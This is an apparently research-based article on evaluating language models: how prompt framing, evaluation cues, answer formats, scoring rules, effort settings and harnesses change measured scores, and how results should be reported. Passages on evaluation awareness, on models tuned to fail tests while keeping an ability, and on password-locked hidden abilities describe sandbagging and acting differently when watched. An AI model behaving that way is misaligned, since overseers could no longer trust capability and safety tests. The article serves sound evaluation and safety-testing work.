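- **Shorter reasoning:** The model writes fewer steps before it answers.
- **Imitation:** The model produces the kind of answer that a hurried person would give.
- **Wording alone:** The extra words change the token probabilities for no deeper reason, as an unrelated sentence might.
- **Reaction to a test:** The model answers differently because the prompt indicates that someone is evaluating it.

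A bare answer has no written reasoning to shorten, so telling the model it is being timed can affect the answer only through imitation, wording or a reaction to being tested. But if Claude Sonnet 4.5 did hidden reasoning before it replied to the commenter, the claim that it was being timed could have shortened that reasoning.

Telling a model to behave like a human doesn't always change its performance. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, some told the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. Neither the offer of money nor the instruction had a detectable effect on performance.

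The models got every addition right with a neutral prompt, so an offer of money couldn't improve those scores. Sudoku and counting zeros left plenty of room for improvement, with average scores of 25% and 27%. But each model attempted each task only 20 times per prompt, so one extra correct answer changed its score by 5 points, and small effects on individual models would be hard to detect. The models that could reason did so at high effort. The result is good evidence against a large general benefit from promising a model money, but it doesn't cover bare answers.

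### Threats, insults and irrelevant sentences

A threat can change a model's answers when the question leaves it room to guess. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to use a text to label facts such as a person's occupation. When the text didn't contain the information, the correct label was "cannot determine". Adding one sentence that threatened the model with evaluation made GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, choose this label less often, even though the sentence demanded accuracy.

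When the text contradicted what the models might remember about a famous person of the same name, they answered from memory at most 0.1% of the time, whatever the prompt added. This suggests that framing matters more when the evidence leaves the answer open. Answering 1025 modulo 57 without written working may be similar, even though the question has only one right answer, because the model can't reliably work it out in one pass.

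Studies of politeness show that the effect of wording is hard to predict. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), models did better with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though none of the differences was significant for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that GPT-4o did worse on 50 questions when the prompts were polite than when they were rude. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found clear differences between the four models it studied. It also cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT 4 scored between 73.9% and 79.1% across eight levels of politeness, with 76.5% for the rudest prompt and 75.8% for the politest.

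*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) also found that politeness sometimes raises performance and sometimes lowers it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that emotional sentences have weak and uneven effects, with arithmetic among the less affected tasks. The average change can be near zero even when results on individual questions change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

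*Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes a search that found irrelevant prompts that made models choose more correct answers, more wrong ones, or more even numbers. An ordinary sentence about a deadline would probably have a smaller effect, since nobody has selected it for its influence. But because irrelevant text can change a model's answers, a change after a sentence about a deadline is weak evidence that the model responded to the sentence's meaning.

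### Being tested is a separate claim

The prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test as well as speed, so the word "test" alone could have changed the answer. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared exam-like prompts with realistic ones on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The exam-like prompts lengthened the model's chain of thought by hundreds of characters or more, with limited and inconsistent gains in accuracy. But they also asked the model to show its work, while the realistic prompts asked for only the answer, so the extra length may have come from those instructions rather than from a reaction to being tested.

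The same study varied what the prompt praised. Praising caution modestly improved accuracy at high reasoning effort and led to fewer confident wrong answers. Praising competence made replies shorter and riskier. A claim about speed could similarly change how often a model guesses, without changing what it can work out.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 35 open models could distinguish test situations from real ones. When the models were told they were being tested, 21 got worse at this and 14 got better.

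They also gave 35 models harmful requests. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real. If they had used only the grader prompt, they could easily have attributed the whole drop to the models reacting to being tested.

These safety results may not carry over to arithmetic. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes research that found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. It also reports that the evidence is mixed on how awareness of a test changes behaviour.

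### Telling GPT-4o to think secretly

If telling a model that it is being rushed can make its bare answers worse, encouraging it to think might make them better. In an informal trial on a forum, someone asked GPT-4o for 382 × 4837 (1,847,734) and allowed only the number as a reply. The prompt told the model to be "sneakily, secretly thinking" before it answered. GPT-4o was right once in the first 1,000 attempts and never in the next 5,000.

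When asked plainly for only the number, the model had been right 0 times in 4,000. One correct answer in 6,000 is not significantly different from that, so the trial gives no evidence that the instruction helped.

The trial also tested whether a longer prompt gives the model more time to think. An earlier prompt of 124 tokens had produced 10 correct answers in 1,000, and shorter variants had done worse. The prompt about secret thinking was 122 tokens long, so if length had been the reason for the earlier success, the new prompt should have produced about 60 correct answers in 6,000. The difference more likely came from the earlier prompt's content, but the trial was too informal to show which part of it mattered.

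### A test that could separate the causes

None of these studies varied the claim about time, the claim about a test and the answer format independently. A better experiment would use the modulo questions from 970 to 1025 and add one of five sentences to each:

- **Neutral:** "This is one question from a list."
- **Timed:** "You have 4 seconds to answer."
- **Tested:** "This question is part of a test."
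- **Timed and tested:** "This is a test of how fast you can answer."
- **Hurried person:** "Answer as a person in a hurry would."

The tester would ask every version twice, once for the answer alone with thinking off and once with written reasoning allowed. The four explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Bare answer | Written reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | No change | The timed sentence shortens the reasoning, and any change in accuracy comes from the missing steps |
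| Imitation | The timed and hurried-person sentences both favour answers that rushed people give | The same change, even when the reasoning is equally long |
| Wording alone | Different wordings of one claim vary as much as different claims do | The same irregular variation |
| Reaction to a test | The tested sentence changes answers even without a mention of time | The tested sentence changes answers or reasoning without a mention of time |

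More than one explanation could be right, so the experiment should estimate the size of each effect. The neutral sentence matters because any extra sentence might change the answer. Each claim also needs several wordings, perhaps ten. If ten ways of saying "You have 4 seconds" produce widely different answers, the average effect of any one wording is weak evidence about time pressure. With five claims, ten wordings and 56 questions, the bare-answer half needs 2,800 prompts.

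Using token probabilities, the tester could run this half with far fewer requests. GPT-4.1's answers to these questions are single tokens, so one request per prompt can show how the probability moves between 56, 58, 59 and 25. A shift from 59 to 58 would look like an effect of wording, while a shift from 59 to 25 would look more like imitation. To confirm imitation, the tester would also need answers from people with a real 4-second limit.

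If a model doesn't return probabilities, the tester has to count replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates that average p, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many independent replies:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a fall from 50% to 40%, p is 0.45 and d is 0.10, so n is about 390. Five chats are far too few to detect such a change. Even 390 replies to one question would show an effect only on that question, so the tester should spread the replies over many questions and wordings.

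When the model can write out its reasoning, the tester can swap that reasoning between prompts. Suppose the timed prompt produces short reasoning and a wrong answer. The tester places that reasoning after the neutral prompt and has the model give only the final answer. If the answer is still wrong, the short reasoning is enough to cause the error. If the answer becomes correct, the sentence about timing must also have affected the original answer directly. The tester can check this with the reverse swap, placing the reasoning from the neutral prompt after the timed prompt.

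The layout of the question should vary too, because an exam-like format can suggest a test. Nayan and colleagues used prompts that combined formal and casual layouts with test and real-use situations. Llama-3.1-8B had scored 0.644 at recognising tests in ordinary transcripts, where 0.5 is chance, but its score fell to 0.491 with these prompts because it had mostly been recognising the format. If the tester writes the bare-answer questions like an exam and the others like a chat, the model's reaction to being tested could be mistaken for an effect of leaving out the reasoning.

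## How should a test be scored and reported when format changes the result?

Llama-3.3-70B solved about a quarter of Qu and Gomes's word problems with bare answers and nearly all of them with a chain of thought. Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things, so a tester has to decide which one matters before choosing the settings. The tester then needs a rule for marking each reply, which can also change the score.

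### Match the condition to the question

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable condition | How to treat a reply in a broken format |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do at best | Thinking on, plenty of tokens, useful tools and the best prompt available | Repair it or run the question again |
| What the model does in a particular product | The product's own prompt, format, token cap and thinking setting | Count it as a failure if the product's software would reject it |
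| What the model can do in one pass | Thinking off, answer only, and zero reasoning tokens in the usage figures | Report it separately, because it isn't a calculation error |

A score measured in one answer format can be a poor guide to performance in another. GPT-4o did far worse on Fan's hard problems with an answer-only JSON schema than in free text, so a developer whose software needs that schema would learn little from the free-text score. For a one-pass test, the best questions have answers that fit in a single token.

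### Why a test for dangerous abilities needs strong elicitation

A model that succeeds under a restrictive condition has the ability, but failure doesn't rule it out. If Qu and Gomes's problems had been about building a weapon, a tester who allowed only bare answers would have badly underestimated what the model could do once a user let it write out its reasoning.

Elicitation is the choice of prompts, settings and tools meant to bring out a model's best performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses it when testing for dangerous abilities. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what a model could help a skilled or malicious user do. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Under its checklist, testers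 should exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, including a chain of thought.

METR (2024), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, includes a chain of thought in the minimum test setup in its example guidelines. A model that fails a test might succeed later if someone stole and retrained it, or if thousands of users tried prompts that the tester never thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the ability. METR therefore classifies failures by how easily someone could fix them.

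| Type of failure | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix works on almost any task | Breaking a simple format; a wrong token limit that ends the run early; submitting an unchecked answer with tokens to spare |
| Trade-off | A fix that helps on this task may hurt on others | Doing sums mentally when code could do them; checking so carefully that the tokens run out |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | Misunderstanding a technical concept; getting mental arithmetic wrong when the task leaves no alternative |

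When a failure is spurious, METR recommends that testers fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the error, or count the run as a success. If the prompt in a test of GPT-4.1's best performance forbade any working, an answer of 59 to 1025 modulo 57 would therefore be weak evidence of a real failure. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

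Testers can also take elicitation too far. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, point out that anyone can get a 100% score by putting the answers in the prompt. At UK AISI, they tune their prompts on one set of questions and measure the model on another. They also tune for each model separately, because different models respond best to different techniques.

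Even strong elicitation can't prove that an ability is absent. *The Elicitation Game* reports that researchers have brought out hidden abilities in many models, sometimes long after release. METR asks evaluators to claim only that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Evaluators can check their methods on a model trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods don't reveal the ability without the password, they may miss one in another model too.

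### One question, three marks

The result of a multiple-choice question can depend on which part of the model's output the tester reads. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model gives these invented probabilities for the first token of its reply.

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| The | 55% |
| Sure | 20% |
| B | 12% |
| A | 8% |
| C | 3% |
| D | 2% |

Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The model's most likely first token is "The", but B is the most likely of the four option letters. A tester who compares only the four letters marks the model right. A tester who reads the most likely first token gets "The", which is not an option. If the model's full reply is "The answer is A", a tester who extracts the answer from the text marks it wrong.

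Another method compares the probabilities of the full answers, including their wording. The software adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(each token, given the question and the tokens before it)

Scoring each option by its total probability tends to favour short answers. An option with two tokens at 50% each has a total probability of 25%, while one with eight tokens at 80% each has a total of 17%. Dividing the logarithm of each total by the number of tokens reverses the order, because the average token in the longer answer is more likely.

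### The leaderboard discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the testing software. The leaderboard's code compared full answers, while Meta's code, adapted from the original MMLU code, compared letters. Hugging Face ran several models with both programs and with Stanford's HELM, which makes the model generate a letter.

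| Model | Letter probabilities | Generated letter | Full-answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by almost 8 points when scored on letter probabilities but trailed it by about 4 when scored on full answers. GPT-NeoX-20B scored clearly above the 25% expected from guessing only when the software compared full answers. None of the methods let the models reason before answering, so reasoning can't explain the differences. The prompts also varied slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain all of the differences. Hugging Face changed the leaderboard to match the original code.

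Hugging Face acknowledges that comparing only the letters limits the possible answers and may help weaker models too much. Suppose a tester asked GPT-4.1 for 1025 modulo 57 and offered the options 56, 41, 20 and 7. The model could no longer answer 59 or 58, so it might pick the correct answer, 56, even though it would hardly ever give that answer without the options.

Prompts remained a problem after the leaderboard changed its code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says that developers' use of non-standard prompting made their reported MMLU scores hard to compare.

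### When the first token and the written answer disagree

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains why testers once relied on token probabilities. Early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were often impossible to interpret. Chat models follow instructions better, but they may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer, which can make the first-token probabilities of the answer letters misleading.

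In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. They told six chat models to answer MMLU questions with only a single letter. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Questions where the two methods disagreed | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
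| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Similar total scores don't mean that a model gave the same answers under both methods. Mixtral's scores from first-token probabilities and written answers are within half a point of each other, but the two methods disagreed on 9% of the questions. In its written answers, Llama2-7b refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, but its first-token probabilities still gave an answer to score.

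An example in the prompt can also distort the first token. When Wang and colleagues gave models opinion questions with a format example ending in "Answer: C", Llama2-70b's most likely first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when a strict instruction replaced the example.

These models are old, and the disagreement shrank as the Llama models got larger, so the rates don't apply to current systems. First-token scoring measures a reasoning model's one-pass ability only if thinking is off.

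### Getting an answer out of the text

Marking a written answer requires an extraction rule, such as "take the last number in the reply", and a bad rule can invalidate the test. When Wang and colleagues tried to identify the chosen option in replies to the opinion questions, simple text matching was right 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a language model they had trained on hand-labelled replies.

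Testers can also drop the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers freely and a second language model checks the answer against a reference. The paper found that models could often answer questions from popular multiple-choice tests by seeing only the options. Answer matching agreed with human grading better than multiple choice did, and using it changed the rankings of several models.

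The second model can make mistakes, so someone needs to check its grades. For each new AI system, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically have human experts grade 50 answers per test and compare the results with the automatic grades. Their automatic grader can also mark a reply "no answer", which separates a refusal from a wrong answer. Grading a number such as 56 doesn't require a second model, but the tester still has to find the number in the reply.

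### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

In this hypothetical example, a tester asks a model 200 modulo questions with thinking off. The model answers each question twice, once as a plain number and once in JSON.

| Result | Plain number | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 130 |
| Wrong | 46 | 30 |
| Unreadable | 4 | 40 |
| Correct among all replies | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Correct among readable replies | 76.5% | 81.3% |

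JSON looks 10 points worse if the tester counts unreadable replies as failures and almost 5 points better if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out could bias the score, because the model might break the format more often on hard questions, where it starts to explain its working.

The tester then reads the 40 unreadable JSON replies. In 22, the answer is correct but a bracket is missing or there is extra text around the JSON. Another 6 contain a wrong answer, and 12 reach the token cap before giving any answer. Adding the 22 brings the JSON score to 152 correct answers, or 76%. The four unreadable plain replies contain no answer, so the plain score stays at 75%. Requiring JSON therefore did little or no harm to the model's arithmetic, but a product that rejects broken JSON would still receive correct answers to only 65% of the questions.

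### Comparing two formats on the same questions

The model answered every question in both formats, so the tester can compare the results question by question. Unreadable replies count as failures in this table.

| | JSON correct | JSON not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain number correct** | 118 | 32 |
| **Plain number not correct** | 12 | 38 |

Only the 44 questions with different results affect the gap. The plain number won 32 of them and JSON won 12, so the difference is (32 − 12)/200, or 10 points. If b and c are those two counts and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is:

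√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(32 + 12 − 400/200) / 200 ≈ 3.2 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the tester had treated the two sets of replies as unrelated, it would have run from 1 to 19. Pairing the replies by question narrows the interval because some questions are easy or hard in both formats.

Asking each question several times also reduces the uncertainty, though often by less than testers might expect. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically average five answers per question. Suppose a model scores 75% and four-fifths of the variance in its results comes from differences between questions. With 200 questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 3.1 points. Five answers to each question lower it to 2.8. Asking 1,000 questions once each takes the same number of requests and lowers it to 1.4.

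NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models that can separate the sources of variation in test scores. It tested this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that the approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

### The same model under different settings

Effort settings can change a model's rank even when every model takes the same test. In *SpaceXAI*, Artificial Analysis lists these scores on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge.

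| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | $2.92 | 10.3 minutes |
| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | $6.18 | 20.5 minutes |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 35 | $7.77 | 25.0 minutes |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | $4.68 | 12.4 minutes |

At low effort, Grok 4.7 only matches the score of the older Grok 4.6 at its highest setting. At high effort, Grok 4.7 scores 4 points higher than at low effort but costs about twice as much.

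On version 4.3.2 of the index, Grok 4.7 had scored 42 at low effort and 46 at high. The tests changed between versions, so the 11-point drop doesn't mean the model got worse. Two tests that make up 30% of version 5.0.1 were not on Artificial Analysis's list for version 4.3. A score on this index therefore needs a version number as well as an effort level.

The software around a model can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, programs that show the model each game and carry out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

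| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

This gap comes from context management, which determines what earlier work the model can still access, and not from answer format. The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort levels. At max effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Outside testers may be unable to reproduce the last row because OpenAI's API doesn't let them turn off Astra's reasoning.

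OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the claim that these features matter.

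ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its developer's own features. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize now plans to publish both results with clear labels.

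### What a report must state

Standards for reporting these details are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* is an example of detailed reporting. It gives the number of repeats and the scoring method for each test, along with prompts and general settings. For example, models without reasoning can write up to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models get the maximum their developers allow. It also includes the retry policy, under which the software retries a failed request up to 30 times so that most connection errors don't count as wrong answers.

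The next table shows the details a report needs, using the invented JSON test as an example.

| Detail | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | "What is 1025 modulo 57? Reply in JSON with one field, answer." The number 1025 changes with each question. No system prompt and no examples. |
| Thinking setting | Off, with zero reasoning tokens in every usage record |
| Token cap | 50 tokens per reply; 12 replies reached the cap without an answer |
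| Format | JSON, which the prompt requests but the software does not enforce |
| Extraction rule | The main score accepts only valid JSON with a whole number in the answer field. For a second score, a person reads the rejected replies. |
| Number of samples | 200 questions, with one reply to each |
| Uncertainty | 65% correct, with a 95% interval of 58% to 72%; 10 points below plain numbers, with a paired interval of 4 to 16 points |

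The report should also name the model version, any harness and the date of the test. The date matters because a developer can change how it serves a model. Fan attributed Claude Sonnet 4.6's much lower score in a rerun to such a change.
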